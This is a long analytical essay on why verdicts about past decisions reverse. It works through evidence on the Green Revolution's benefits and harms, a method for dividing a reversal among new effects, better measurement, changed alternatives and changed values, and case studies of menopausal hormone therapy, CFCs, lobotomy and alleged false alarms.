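During the 1970s critics argued that the seeds favoured the rich. The new varieties needed irrigation, fertilizer and credit, and large landowners had more of all three. The criticism about access has held up. *Effect of Early Life Exposure to the Green Revolution on Aging Outcomes* (Gawai, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) summarizes research showing that high-caste and large farmers had better access to the new technology and that women farmers gained less than men. Adoption also varied by region, and by the end of the first decade farmers grew the new varieties on more than 99% of Punjab's rice land, against about 25% in the mostly rain-fed states of eastern India.

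Some critics went further and expected the poor to end up worse off. The data on child survival contradict that prediction. In *The Green Revolution and Infant Mortality in India*, Bharadwaj, Fenske and colleagues (2018) found that as farmers adopted the new varieties, infant deaths fell more in low-caste and rural families than in others. Cheaper food probably explains part of this, since poor households spend so much of their income on it. But child survival doesn't measure land or income, and large farmers may well have made most of the profit even though poor families had the largest gains in survival. Survival also improved more for boys than for girls.

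The criticism that the Green Revolution widened inequality between continents is harder to dismiss. Much of Africa lived on cassava, sorghum and millet, and breeders had no high-yielding varieties of these crops until the 1980s. Gollin and colleagues think this helps explain why South-East Asia and Africa diverged in the late twentieth century.

In the best-known attack, *The Violence of the Green Revolution* (1991), the Indian activist Vandana Shiva argued that the new farming had exhausted Punjab's soil and water, replaced many crops with a few, and made farmers dependent on bought inputs. She also linked it to the state's political violence in the 1980s. The claims about water and crop diversity look stronger now than they did then. The claim about violence is much harder to test, because it concerns a single state with plenty of other reasons for conflict.

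Punjab kept growing rice and wheat because of government policy as well as seeds. The government buys both crops at guaranteed prices, and in Quartz's *Delhi smog has its roots in India's green revolution* a farmer complains that officials in effect decide when to sow and harvest. Punjab's farmers are willing to grow other crops if their incomes stay as high and steady.

Gollin and colleagues found that the new varieties slowed population growth and left less land under food crops than there would otherwise have been. These findings contradicted two other fears, that extra food would fuel a population boom and cancel the gains, and that more profitable farms would spread into forests.

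### How to measure something that spread everywhere

Economists can't simply compare countries that used the new varieties with countries that didn't, because by 2010 the varieties had reached all 90 developing countries in Gollin and colleagues' sample. But the varieties arrived at different times. Breeders released high-yielding wheat outside Mexico in 1965, rice and maize in 1966, barley in 1979, millet in 1982 and cassava in 1984. Wheat, rice and maize came first largely because scientists in rich countries had already worked on them for decades. So a country that happened to grow wheat got high-yielding varieties nearly twenty years before a country that grew cassava, for reasons that had little to do with its government or economic prospects.

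Gollin and colleagues used this accident in two steps. They first compared the yields of each improved crop with those of other crops in the same country and year. The other crops included nine minor ones, such as quinoa and buckwheat, that breeders had largely ignored. Before breeders released a crop's first improved variety, its yields followed the same trend as those of the other crops. Afterwards its yields grew faster than theirs, by about 1.3 percentage points a year for cereals, 0.9 for roots and tubers, and 0.7 for beans and other pulses.

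The second step was to predict how much each country should have gained, given what it grew before any of this started:

predicted yield ÷ yield without the new varieties = the sum, over all crops, of (the crop's share of food output in 1961–64) × e^(yearly gain × years since release)

A hypothetical country that grew only wheat would have had a ratio of e^(0.013 × 15), or 1.22, in 1980, and 1.80 in 2010. One that grew only cassava would have had no gain in 1980 and a ratio of 1.26 in 2010. The economists then checked whether countries with larger predicted gains had faster income growth and slower population growth, giving more weight to the gains where more people worked on farms.

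The method assumes that without the new seeds, wheat and rice countries would have kept pace with the rest. Before 1965 their incomes kept pace but their populations didn't, so the economists adjusted for the earlier population difference, which made the estimated effect slightly stronger. The assumption may still be wrong for the decades after 1965, because many rice-growing countries are in Asia, where economies took off for many reasons. Similar income growth before 1965 can't rule out that rice countries had some other advantage afterwards.

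### What a ten-year delay would have cost

By 2010, according to Gollin and colleagues, the new varieties had raised food-crop yields by 44% in the average country, not counting any further gains from farmers moving land and labour between crops. To judge the Green Revolution, they compared what happened with a world in which it never took place, and estimated that income per person in developing countries would have been 51% lower in 2010. They rightly put little trust in that number. Companies or national institutes would probably have bred similar crops eventually, and countries might have found other ways to grow their economies.

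Their preferred alternative is a Green Revolution that starts ten years later. With that delay, income per person in 2010 would have been 17% lower, a loss of $1,273 a year on average and $392 in today's least developed countries. Losses up to 2010 would have totaled about $83 trillion, roughly a year of world output. There would also have been 223 million more people, because the new varieties reduced births by more than they reduced deaths. Whether a smaller population counts for or against the decision is an ethical question.

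The headline figure changed between the drafts and the published paper. Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2016), the first draft, estimated that planting 10% more of a country's cropland with the new varieties raised income per person by about 15%, and Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2018) kept that figure. Both drafts covered 84 countries and relied on where the climate suits each crop, while the published paper uses release dates and the crops that countries actually grew. The drafts' 15% measures the effect of an increase in planting, whereas the published paper's 17% measures the effect of a delay. The underlying size of the effect barely changed. If the draft's 15% compounds, a country that went from planting none of its cropland with the new varieties to planting half would have doubled its income, and the published paper also implies a doubling for the whole Green Revolution compared with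 none.

The yield estimate is more secure than the income estimate. Breeders' own trials and farm surveys had already shown large yield gains, but at least one other analysis with a similar design found no benefit to national income and a decline in manufacturing. The $83 trillion also leaves out health gains and environmental damage, which both matter a great deal for the verdict. Gollin sat on a panel that assesses the work of CGIAR, the network of centres that bred many of the varieties, while he was writing early drafts.

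### Children who survived

Von der Goltz, Dar and colleagues (2020), in *Health Impacts of the Green Revolution*, supplied much of the missing evidence on health. They used surveys in which women in 37 countries recalled their children's births and deaths, and limited the sample to about 600,000 births between 1961 and 2000 to rural mothers who had never moved. Nobody had recorded which villages grew the new varieties, so the researchers estimated this by combining maps of the crops grown in each square of about 10 kilometres with national figures on how fast each crop switched to the new varieties. They then tested whether infant deaths fell faster in the parts of a country whose crops had switched sooner.

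The share of babies in the sample who died before their first birthday fell from 18% in 1961–65 to 8% by the late 1990s. The new varieties account for 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points of this fall, or between a quarter and a half. The result held when the researchers compared siblings, and when they allowed for mothers' education and access to health care. UC San Diego's *Green Revolution Saved Over 100 Million Infant Lives in Developing World* estimates that the new varieties were preventing 3 to 6 million infant deaths a year by 2000. This estimate is rougher, because it seems to apply a result from rural families in 37 countries to the entire developing world. CGIAR's assessment panel also helped pay for this research.

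Other teams, using different data, also found that infant deaths fell with improved crop varieties. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the actual area planted with the new varieties in each Indian district. They found that a typical difference in adoption (one standard deviation) cut infant deaths by 0.5 percentage points, from an average of 9.5%. *The influence of improved wheat and maize varieties on infant mortality* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers 65,362 births in rural China between 1954 and 1987, including the famine of 1959–61. As breeders improved wheat and maize, infant deaths fell more in counties well suited to those crops, even when the researchers excluded the famine years. The difference was much smaller, though, at about 0.14 percentage points between a typical county and one that was considerably better suited.

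### Did the seeds prevent a famine?

Historians have challenged, on several grounds, the popular story that Borlaug's wheat saved India from starving. SciTechDaily's *The Green Revolution* (2022) describes Kapil Subramanian's 2015 argument that India's gains also depended on rural electricity to run irrigation pumps and on a government that managed the markets for grain, credit and farm supplies. The article also reports that Jacob van Etten, an agricultural scientist, re-examined a Guatemalan village that the economist Theodore Schultz had made famous as a place held back by old technology. Van Etten found that the farmers were inventive and got good returns but lacked land, credit and fair access to markets.

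The dates also fit the famine story badly. Brainerd and Menon write that India has had no famine since independence in 1947, almost twenty years before farmers planted the new seeds. Famines can also happen without a great shortage of food. The economist Amartya Sen argued that in Bengal in 1943 food supplies had not fallen exceptionally, but many people could no longer afford to eat. Better seeds help people eat by making food cheaper, but imports, relief work and rationing help too.

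This conflicts less with the economists' estimates than it may seem to. Gollin and colleagues compare crops within the same country and year, which removes the effect of anything that helped all crops equally, but not the effect of pumps and fertilizer that went mainly to wheat and rice. The 44% is therefore best read as the combined effect of the seeds and the water and fertilizer that farmers used to get the most from them. It is reasonable to credit that package with saving millions of children's lives. The claim that the seeds alone prevented a specific Indian famine is much weaker, because it also depends on how much grain India could have imported and how well officials would have distributed it.

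### Fertilizer in the water

The package also had harmful effects, and the most cleverly designed study of them looks at fertilizer. Farmers spread fertilizer when they sow, and some of it washes into rivers and wells. Nitrogen in the water peaks in January in India's northern wheat states, while phosphate peaks in September in the rice states of the south and east. So two babies conceived in the same month in different states can start life with very different exposure. Brainerd and Menon combined this pattern with water tests and three national health surveys taken between 1992 and 2006. They focused on the month of conception because early pregnancy is the stage most sensitive to these chemicals.

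Babies conceived when the water held more fertilizer chemicals were more likely to die, especially in their first month, and survivors were shorter and lighter for their age. The children of poor, uneducated rural women suffered most. Riley (2012), in *Unit 4 Macro*, reports from an early version of the research that a 10% rise in the chemicals increased infant deaths by about 4.6% and newborn deaths by about 6%. If the 4.6% is a relative increase, it would mean three or four more infant deaths per thousand births, given the sample's rate of 74 per thousand.

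The exact size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. The researchers matched mothers to water readings by state, and Indian states are huge. Where monthly readings were missing, they used annual averages. Their measure also includes fluoride and chromium, which can come from other sources. Still, the seasonal pattern is hard to explain otherwise, and it implies that some babies died because of how India grew its food.

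Subtracting these deaths from the lives saved would count them twice, because Bharadwaj and colleagues compared total infant deaths in places with more and less of the new crops. Their figures already include any deaths from the extra fertilizer, and infant deaths still fell. Some of the harm is also due to a separate decision, the Indian government's heavy fertilizer subsidies, which encourage farmers to use too much.

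### Diabetes and shorter adults

White rice and wheat replaced millet, barley and sorghum in many Indian diets. In *The Curse of Plenty*, Sekhri and Shastry (2024) studied how this affected people who grew up on the new diet. High-yielding crops need water at exact times, so they spread fastest in districts that had always had plenty of groundwater. The economists compared men born before and after the seeds arrived in 1966, in districts with more and less groundwater. In a survey of 41,554 households, they found that diabetes had risen among the men born later in the water-rich districts.

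Sekhri explained the result in an American Economic Association interview, *Agricultural productivity and chronic disease* (2024). The effect comes from areas where rice expanded a lot, which fits medical evidence linking white rice to diabetes. It doesn't appear in women. Sekhri suggests that women tend to develop diabetes after menopause and that those in the survey may have been too young. If so, a later survey should find the effect in women too.

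Singh's *From Blessing to Burden* reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. Singh compared Indian districts by how much their climate allowed them to gain from the new wheat and rice. Districts with more to gain grew fewer kinds of crops, grew less lentil and millet, and had less protein and fewer vitamins and minerals available. People exposed to these changes in early childhood grew up shorter and were more likely to have metabolic syndrome, a cluster of problems such as high blood pressure and high blood sugar. Singh concludes that poorer childhood nutrition reduced the long-term health benefits of rising incomes. Some of the shorter adults may also be people who would have died as infants without the new crops. Their survival would lower the average height even if nobody's diet got worse.

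Gawai and colleagues, however, found no lasting effect on the number of chronic conditions when they linked a national survey of Indians aged 45 and over to the spread of the new crops around the time of their birth. Among people from disadvantaged groups and rural areas, those with more exposure did better on tests of memory and thinking, by 0.08 to 0.13 standard deviations for a typical difference in exposure, partly because they had stayed in school longer. This weakens the case for general damage to health but doesn't refute the result on diabetes, because a total of eight conditions, counted in men and women together, could easily hide a rise in one condition among men.

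Some also claim that the grain itself got worse. *The Toxic Legacy of the Green Revolution*, an opinion piece in The Bhutanese, cites a study in which zinc fell by 33% in Indian rice and 30% in wheat, while arsenic in rice rose by 1,493%. The loss of zinc could matter for people who eat little besides these grains. The arsenic figure is impossible to interpret without knowing the starting level.

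### Water that took decades to run down

Pumping groundwater helps produce a harvest this year but may leave someone else short of water decades later. Wells don't go dry at once, so the depletion was easy to ignore in the 1970s. In 2009 Matthew Rodell and colleagues used satellite measurements of gravity to estimate that Punjab, Haryana and Rajasthan had lost 109 cubic kilometres of groundwater in just over six years. Farmers there were using groundwater that rain wasn't replacing, so part of the harvest that India celebrated in earlier decades was grown with water that is no longer available for later ones.

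Pumping may also have released arsenic, which occurs naturally underground. *Agriculture and Arsenic*, a preliminary draft by Jha, uses official tests of rural drinking water from 2009 to 2017. In districts rich in groundwater, 50% to 70% more settlements had arsenic above India's safety limit, relative to the average. The proposed mechanism is that as pumps drain an aquifer, the soil compresses and pushes arsenic into the remaining water. The worst-affected districts had aquifers of medium thickness and, in the 1980s, far more deep tubewells, which each pump about fifteen times as much as an ordinary one.

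Farmers in the districts with the thickest aquifers expanded the new crops the most, but once Jha allows for other differences between districts, those districts have no more arsenic than districts with thin aquifers. Jha suggests that pumping hasn't yet drained the thick aquifers enough to compress the soil, but calls the evidence speculative. So a link between deep pumping and arsenic is plausible, but the evidence for a simple link between the seeds and arsenic is weaker.

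According to Jha, arsenic became a policy concern in India only in the 2010s, although the pumping began in the 1960s. Doctors in West Bengal had diagnosed arsenic poisoning from well water by the 1980s, so the delay was partly geological and partly a failure to look. About 50 million Indians now live with contaminated groundwater.

### When effects occurred and when people measured them

| Effect | When it occurred | When researchers measured it | Who measured it |
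|---|---|---|---|
| Indian farmers switch to new wheat | 1960s | 1960s–1970s | Farm statistics of the time |
| Higher yields in developing countries | 1960s–2000s | 2000s–2020s | Plant scientists and economists, including Gollin and colleagues |
| Higher incomes | From the mid-1970s | 2010s–2020s | Gollin and colleagues |
| Fewer infant deaths | 1960s–1990s | 2010s–2020s | Bharadwaj and colleagues; von der Goltz and colleagues |
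| Infant deaths from fertilizer in water | By the 1990s, probably earlier | 2010s | Brainerd and Menon |
| Falling groundwater | From about the 1970s | 2000s, by satellite | Rodell and colleagues |
| More diabetes in men born after 1966 | Mostly from the 2000s | 2020s | Sekhri and Shastry |
| Shorter adults, more metabolic disease | Childhoods from 1966, adult illness later | 2020s | Singh |
| Better memory and thinking in later life | 2010s | 2020s | Gawai and colleagues |
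| Arsenic linked to deep pumping | Pumping from the 1960s, tests from 2009 | 2020s | Jha |

Some of these gaps were unavoidable. Nobody could have detected in 1975 the diabetes that a man born in 1967 would develop later. But more children were already surviving in 1975, and researchers took more than forty years to connect their survival to the new crops using records of individual births. Economists had modelled the effect on child health by 2003, but a direct test needed surveys with precise locations, detailed crop maps and methods that came into wide use only later.

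The Green Revolution's benefits generally came early and its harms late, as people usually expect, but researchers did not measure them in that order. Shiva's complaints about water came nearly thirty years before the large studies of infant deaths. A careful judge in 1991 could have seen full granaries and falling water tables, but had no good estimate of the fall in infant deaths, which may be the biggest benefit.

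Some effects will never be measured well. India began testing its rivers and wells systematically only in the late 1970s, and had just 188 monitoring stations in the first years, compared with 870 by 2005. Researchers therefore can't use water measurements to find out how fertilizer affected babies in 1970.

### Do the costs overturn the verdict?

If the alternative was a ten-year delay, the harms found so far qualify the verdict but don't overturn it. In India, infant deaths fell even after counting the harm from fertilizer. The evidence on diabetes and height points to harm that reduces the health gains, but none of it suggests a loss close to the scale of millions of infant deaths a year. Nobody has added up all the effects in one unit, so this is a judgement, but the benefits look much larger than the harms.

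The answer is less favorable for some groups. A family that drinks arsenic from a village well may be worse off than it would have been without deep pumping. Men in the rice districts face a higher risk of diabetes, although many of them might not have survived infancy in a hungrier India. The rural poor had the largest gains in child survival but also suffered most from contaminated water. For most African farmers, the main drawback was the delay, because they waited decades for varieties of the crops they grew.

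The verdict is also worse if the Green Revolution is compared with a better-run version of it. India could have planted the same seeds while charging more for fertilizer and for the electricity that runs the pumps, buying lentils and millet at guaranteed prices as well as wheat and rice, and testing its wells earlier. Most of the known harms would probably have been smaller, and most of the lives would still have been saved. This is a much stronger criticism of how governments ran the Green Revolution than of the decision to have it.

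Groundwater depletion is the harm most likely to change this assessment. The size of the other harms is at least starting to become clear, but depletion will mostly hurt farmers whose wells have not yet run dry. If harvests in Punjab fall sharply as a result, the Green Revolution's net effect there could look much worse in 2060 than it does today, even if its net effect across the developing world remains clearly positive.

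## Finding out why a verdict changed

If Punjab's wells run dry and opinion turns against the Green Revolution again, who got it wrong in 1970 will depend on why the verdict changed. New effects may have occurred, or someone may have measured the old ones better. The alternative against which the decision is judged may have changed, because a substitute appeared or failed. Or the judges may have come to value different things.

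The first step is to check that both verdicts are about the same decision, which they often aren't in arguments about DDT. If they are, the next step is to write out each verdict as a sum, listing the effects counted, the size and weight of each, and the alternative used for comparison. The last step is to explain the differences between the two sums.

### The evidence for each cause

An effect is new if it occurred after the first verdict. The best evidence of this is dated records, such as death registers, malaria counts or measurements of well depth. The first judges may have been right about everything that had happened when they gave their verdict. A fair judgment of the original decision-maker depends on whether anyone could have forecast the later effects.

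A verdict changed because of better measurement if the effect had already occurred but people had missed it or got its size wrong. To show this, researchers need to apply the new method to the old period, as they did when they measured eggshells that museums had collected before DDT. In such cases the decision-maker was mistaken about the facts of the time, but was at fault only if a better measurement was available. For example, it is fair to criticize an official for skipping a cheap water test in 1970, but not for lacking a satellite.

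A verdict can change because the alternatives to a decision changed, even if the decision's own effects stayed the same. The evidence for this is when a substitute became available and how well it worked. A substitute that appears later is a good reason to stop, but it doesn't count against the original choice, since nobody could have picked it then. A substitute's failure can count against that choice, because the decision-maker may have been relying on the substitute and could have tested it.

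If two judges accept the same facts and the same alternative but still disagree, the explanation is changed values. Old documents record what people counted as a benefit or a harm. This explanation is easy to overuse. The US Department of Agriculture counted safety to wildlife in DDT's favour, though people often assume that officials in the 1950s didn't care about wildlife. The department may have cared less than later judges did, but it was also wrong about the facts. Where values did change, the decision-maker may have done well by the standards of the time. Whether later standards deserve more authority is a separate question.

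### Dividing up a reversal

Suppose that by the first verdict a pesticide has produced 120 units of benefit and 20 units of harm, including 10 to wildlife. The verdict is +100. Forty years later it is −60, and an evaluator wants to explain the fall of 160.

The evaluator changes one thing at a time. Since the first verdict, the pesticide has done 70 more units of harm, 20 of them to wildlife, which brings the verdict down to +30. Better measurement then adds 30 units of early harm that people had missed, 10 of them to wildlife, so the verdict falls to 0. A substitute has appeared that is worth 20 more than the old alternative, so the verdict falls to −20. Finally, today's judges give harm to wildlife twice the weight it had in the first verdict. That harm now totals 40 units, so the verdict falls by another 40, to −60.

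If the evaluator changes the weights first, the shares are different. At the start there are only 10 units of harm to wildlife, so doubling their weight lowers the total by only 10. The new harms then lower it by 90 instead of 70, because 20 units of them are harm to wildlife and count double.

| Cause | Share if weights change last | Share if weights change first |
|---|---|---|
| New effects | −70 | −90 |
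| Corrected measurements | −30 | −40 |
| Changed comparison | −20 | −20 |
| Changed weights | −40 | −10 |
| Total | −160 | −160 |

Both columns are correct. Twenty units of the fall occur only because of the new harm to wildlife and the greater concern for it together, so they can't be assigned to either one alone. Another 10 units depend in the same way on the corrected measurements and the greater concern. An evaluator can average the results over every possible order, which economists call the Shapley value and which here gives −80, −35, −20 and −25, but this only splits the shared units equally between their two causes. Readers need to know which order was used, because changing fashions will seem to explain more of the reversal if the evaluator puts the weights last than if they come first.

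Another test avoids the problem by removing one cause at a time from the final verdict. The verdict would still be negative without the changed weights (−20), the corrected measurements (−20) or the substitute (−40). Without the new effects, it would be +30. So only the new effects were necessary for the reversal, whichever order the evaluator prefers.

### The trial that turned doctors against hormones

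Hormone therapy after menopause is a good test case for this because the verdict has changed twice and much of the evidence comes from the same women. The treatment replaces some of the estrogen that the body stops making. Women with a uterus usually take a second hormone, a progestogen, because estrogen alone can cause cancer of the uterine lining. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first product in 1942 for symptoms such as hot flashes. By the 1990s many doctors were also prescribing hormones to prevent disease, since women who took them had fewer heart attacks and fractures. But those women had chosen to take hormones and may have been healthier to begin with.

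The Women's Health Initiative (WHI), a government-funded research programme, removed that problem by assigning the treatment at random. *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) reports on 16,608 women aged 50 to 79, all with a uterus, who took either a daily pill combining the two hormones or a placebo. The researchers planned a trial of eight and a half years, but after an average of 5.2 years its safety board recommended stopping because breast cancers had passed a limit set for the trial and the overall harms exceeded the benefits.

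For every 10,000 women taking the pill for a year, there were 7 more cases of heart disease, 8 more strokes, 8 more blood clots in the lungs and 8 more invasive breast cancers. There were 6 fewer colorectal cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures. On the trial's summary index of serious events, the net harm was 19 extra events per 10,000 women a year, or about one per hundred women over the whole trial. The pill made no difference to the overall death rate.

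The index gave no weight to hot flashes, sleep or mood. This made sense for a trial of whether healthy women should take hormones to prevent disease, in which only about one participant in eight had moderate or severe hot flashes or night sweats. But it made the index a poor guide for a 52-year-old who couldn't sleep. Yet from 2003 the FDA put boxed warnings, its most prominent kind, on all estrogen products, including vaginal creams, without distinguishing women by age. Use of the therapy fell sharply. In 2020, about 2 million American women aged 46 to 65 had a prescription, according to FDA figures. There were about 41 million American women aged 45 to 64 that year.

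### The same women, sorted by age

A second WHI trial tested estrogen alone in women who had had a hysterectomy, and researchers stopped it in 2004 because of strokes. *Postmenopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease by age* (2007) combined the two trials and grouped the women by how long ago menopause had begun. Among women within ten years of it, those taking hormones had 6 fewer cases of heart disease per 10,000 a year than those not taking them. Among women 20 or more years past it, those taking hormones had 17 more. The trend did not meet the researchers' standard for statistical significance, and according to NEJM Clinician it came mainly from the trial of estrogen alone. Women taking hormones had about a third higher risk of stroke, regardless of age.

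Manson, Aragaki and colleagues (2017), in *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Long-term All-Cause and Cause-Specific Mortality*, followed the women in both trials for 18 years. By then 27.1% of those who had taken hormones had died, against 27.6% of those on placebo. Among women who had joined in their fifties, the death rate was 31% lower with hormones during the years of treatment, but only 11% lower over the full 18 years, with a margin of error from 21% lower to 1% higher. The researchers concluded that hormones are reasonable for recently menopausal women with troublesome symptoms, but that the results don't support taking them to prevent disease or live longer.

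The most relevant analysis for women with hot flashes came much later. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Diseases in Women With Vasomotor Symptoms* (2025) reanalyzed the two trials, looking at the women who had such symptoms. According to an editors' note quoted by I.M. Matters (2025), the added risk of heart and artery disease was absent for women in their fifties, substantial for women in their seventies, and unclear for those in between. The estimate for women in their fifties is rough, though. For estrogen alone, Shaughnessy gives a risk 15% lower than on placebo, with a margin of error from 47% lower to 35% higher.

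### The FDA removes the warnings

On November 10, 2025, the FDA asked companies to remove heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warnings. It kept the boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining on estrogen-only products that act on the whole body. Under FDA guidance, the risks of heart disease and breast cancer would stay in an ordinary section of the label. The new labels for products that act on the whole body also advise starting treatment before age 60 or within ten years of menopause. The agency approved the first six labels in February 2026, and EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026) reports further approvals in October.

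The FDA's leaders explained their reasons in a medical journal article, *Updated Labeling for Menopausal Hormone Therapy*. Makary, Nguyen and colleagues argue that the women in the WHI trials were 63 on average, older than most women who seek treatment, and that doctors now seldom use the progestogen the WHI tested. Those are good reasons to change a warning that ignored age and type of product.

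Their case for large health benefits is much weaker. They credit hormones with 25% to 50% fewer fatal cardiovascular events and 35% less Alzheimer's disease, citing articles from 1991 and 1996, the kind of evidence the WHI was set up to check. Their figure of 64% less cognitive decline comes from a Danish study of 343 women. They also write that trials have never found a higher risk of dying from breast cancer, which is true only in a narrow sense. Manson and colleagues estimated 44% more breast cancer deaths among women who had taken the combined pill, though the result just missed statistical significance, with a margin from 3% fewer to 115% more. Women who had taken estrogen alone had 45% fewer.

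Critics also objected to how the FDA decided. The agency relied partly on a two-hour meeting of invited experts in July 2025. Public Citizen, a consumer group, complained that none of them argued for keeping the warnings. Some of the experts had a financial interest in wider use of hormones, according to Axios' *FDA panel backs menopausal hormone therapy* (2025). Michigan Public (2025) reports that the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists supported removing the warnings but told the agency that such a panel was no substitute for a formal advisory committee. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, replied that those committees are slow, expensive and often have conflicts of interest themselves.

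Few of the critics wanted to keep the old labels unchanged. In *US health leaders hailed the benefits of hormone therapy for menopause*, Goodman found wide agreement that the warning never belonged on vaginal estrogen, which hardly affects hormone levels in the blood. Medical societies had been asking the FDA for nearly a decade to remove it, and the agency had refused a petition in 2018. The dispute was mainly over pills, which can cause blood clots. In Scientific American's *FDA Strips Health Risk Warnings from Menopause Hormone Therapy*, WHI researcher Nanette Santoro said that the change was good overall but that the evidence doesn't support the benefits officials claimed.

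### How much of this was a reversal?

The verdict on whether healthy women should take hormones to prevent chronic disease has changed less than headlines suggest. Randomized trials overturned the 1990s view in 2002, and no trial has since overturned their finding. The verdict changed because measurement improved. Earlier studies had compared women who chose hormones with women who didn't, while the trials assigned hormones at random.

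The verdict that changed back concerns women around 50 with bad symptoms. Better measurement was again the largest cause, since most of the new information came from sorting the trials' existing records by age. New effects contributed little, as another decade of data on deaths showed no overall difference. The comparison also changed. Patches may carry less risk of clots than pills, which helps the case for hormones, but two non-hormonal drugs for hot flashes now give women who want to avoid hormones a better alternative than they had in 2002. Values probably changed too. *There's new guidance on menopause symptoms like hot flashes* (Ungar, 2026) describes a growing consensus that doctors should treat the symptoms and not expect women to endure them.

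Under this sorting, the decision to stop the trial looks sound. The people who made it had good evidence that the pill they were testing caused harm, and later work confirmed that the pill was a bad way to prevent disease. The FDA's decision in 2003 is harder to defend, because it applied results from particular pills, in women who were mostly over 60, to every product and every age. Officials could see that limitation at the time. Caution about similar pills was reasonable until the results were analysed by age in 2007, but the boxed warnings stayed for another 18 years.

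### CFCs and lobotomy

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use as refrigerants around 1930. They replaced gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a family if the refrigerator leaked. CFCs don't burn, are barely toxic and hardly react with anything. Because they are stable, they last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974. British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to cut production two years later.

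Most of this reversal came from new effects, because the damage grew as the gas accumulated. The rest came from a new understanding of the chemistry. No safety test available in 1930 would have revealed the problem. The engineers who chose CFCs made a good decision that turned out badly, unlike the companies that kept putting them in spray cans after 1974.

The verdict on lobotomy changed partly because doctors gained an alternative and partly because values changed. The Portuguese neurologist António Egas Moniz shared the 1949 Nobel Prize in medicine for the operation, which cut connections in the frontal lobes of people with severe mental illness. When he began in 1935, the usual alternatives were years in a crowded asylum or treatments that induced comas or convulsions. The first effective antipsychotic drug, chlorpromazine, reached hospitals in the early 1950s, and surgeons soon performed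 far fewer lobotomies. Many doctors had counted the operation a success if the patient became quiet and manageable, but later judges cared more about whether the patient had consented and how the operation had affected their personality.

But better drugs and changing values don't fully excuse the prize. Moniz's first report covered only 20 patients, followed for a few months at most. Doctors in the 1930s could have followed patients longer and more carefully, so part of the mistake was that they didn't.

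### DDT and the Green Revolution by cause

| Change of verdict | Main cause | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| DDT on American farms, from safe to harmful (1952–72) | New effects, as residues built up | Better measurement of harm to birds; substitutes for cotton; more weight on wildlife |
| KwaZulu-Natal's switch away from DDT, from sensible to mistaken (1996–2000) | Changed comparison, as the substitute failed | A malaria drug failed too, which made the switch look worse than it was |
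| The Green Revolution, from triumph to doubtful (1970–91) | New effects, such as falling groundwater | More weight on inequality and the environment |
| The Green Revolution, from doubtful to mostly favourable (1991–2020s) | Better measurement of infant deaths and incomes | Yields kept rising after 1991 |

These are rough judgements, because nobody has put numbers on the shares.

### Stable verdicts are easy to forget

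DDT, hormone therapy, CFCs and lobotomy are all famous partly because opinion about them reversed. These cases can show how a verdict changes, but not how often verdicts change. Few people write histories of verdicts that held, such as the approval of chlorinating drinking water. Someone who learns only from the famous cases will expect most apparent successes to be judged failures later, and may distrust good early evidence just because it is early.

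To find out how often verdicts reverse, researchers would have to choose the decisions before knowing how they turned out. They could take every pesticide a country approved in 1960, for example, and record the verdict on each one every ten years. Approvals that nobody discusses any more would count as much as the approval of DDT.

The first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, a study by the EU's European Environment Agency, looked at hazards from CFCs to "mad cow" disease. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the editors asked contributors to judge past officials in the "spirit of the times" instead of with hindsight. That protects against hindsight bias, but the choice of cases could still bias the study, because in all of them people had evidence of danger and failed to act. The editors also invited industry to send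 in examples of the opposite mistake, in which a government acted against a danger that wasn't real, but found none suitable.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In the second volume, Hansen and Tickner tried to fill the gap with *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which collected 88 cases that someone had described as needless regulation. A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and scientists later became highly confident that the risk didn't exist. Only four qualified: the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976, the warning label on the sweetener saccharin, the FDA's reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn against a blight that never returned.

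About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, including acid rain. The evidence on another third was still unsettled. In most of the others, the government had never acted, or critics had looked at only one of several dangers. The supposed link between the measles vaccine and autism, for instance, was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, but no regulator restricted the vaccine because of it.

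This is good evidence that critics of regulation often cite bad examples. Most of the 88 came from a few books and websites, including work by Milloy, who made the "malaria clock" about DDT. It is much weaker evidence for Hansen and Tickner's larger conclusion, that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings. Four of the 88 complaints survived a strict test, but that doesn't show what share of regulations were unnecessary, because most needless rules probably never attract a famous complaint. The test is also lopsided, because proving that something is harmless is very hard. Leaving out the unsettled cases raises the share from about 5% to 7%, and it would rise further if some of those risks eventually proved imaginary. The agency had also gone looking for missed warnings, so its collection can't show how common they are either.

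Acting on a false alarm can still have been a sensible decision. In January 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. It resembled the virus of 1918, and experts believed that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. The US government set aside $135 million for vaccine and vaccinated 40 million people, but the epidemic never came, and the programme led to some deaths. The flu of 1968 had killed about 33,000 people in the country and cost it $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented half of such a financial loss, the money was well spent at any chance of an epidemic above about 7%, without counting the value of the lives saved. The officials are more open to criticism for how they treated the alternatives. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the disease spread, but according to the minutes,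 the committee never properly discussed the idea.

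## Is there a date at which the verdict is final?

Nothing that has happened since 1976 can change what information officials had when they ordered the swine flu vaccinations that year. The date of the decision is therefore a natural choice for the final verdict. The main alternatives are the date when the decision's effects have run out and the end of history. It's also possible that no date is final.

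### The date of the decision

The best case for judging a decision by what people could know at the time is that it encourages better decisions later. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering argues that nobody can change a past decision, so the reason to call it right or wrong is to influence the next one. In its example, a doctor can choose a procedure that always causes 10 minutes of pain, or one that causes 20 minutes in a tenth of patients and none in the rest. The doctor picks the second because it causes 2 minutes on average, but the patient is in the unlucky tenth. Blaming the doctor would encourage a switch to the first procedure, which would cause future patients five times as much pain on average.

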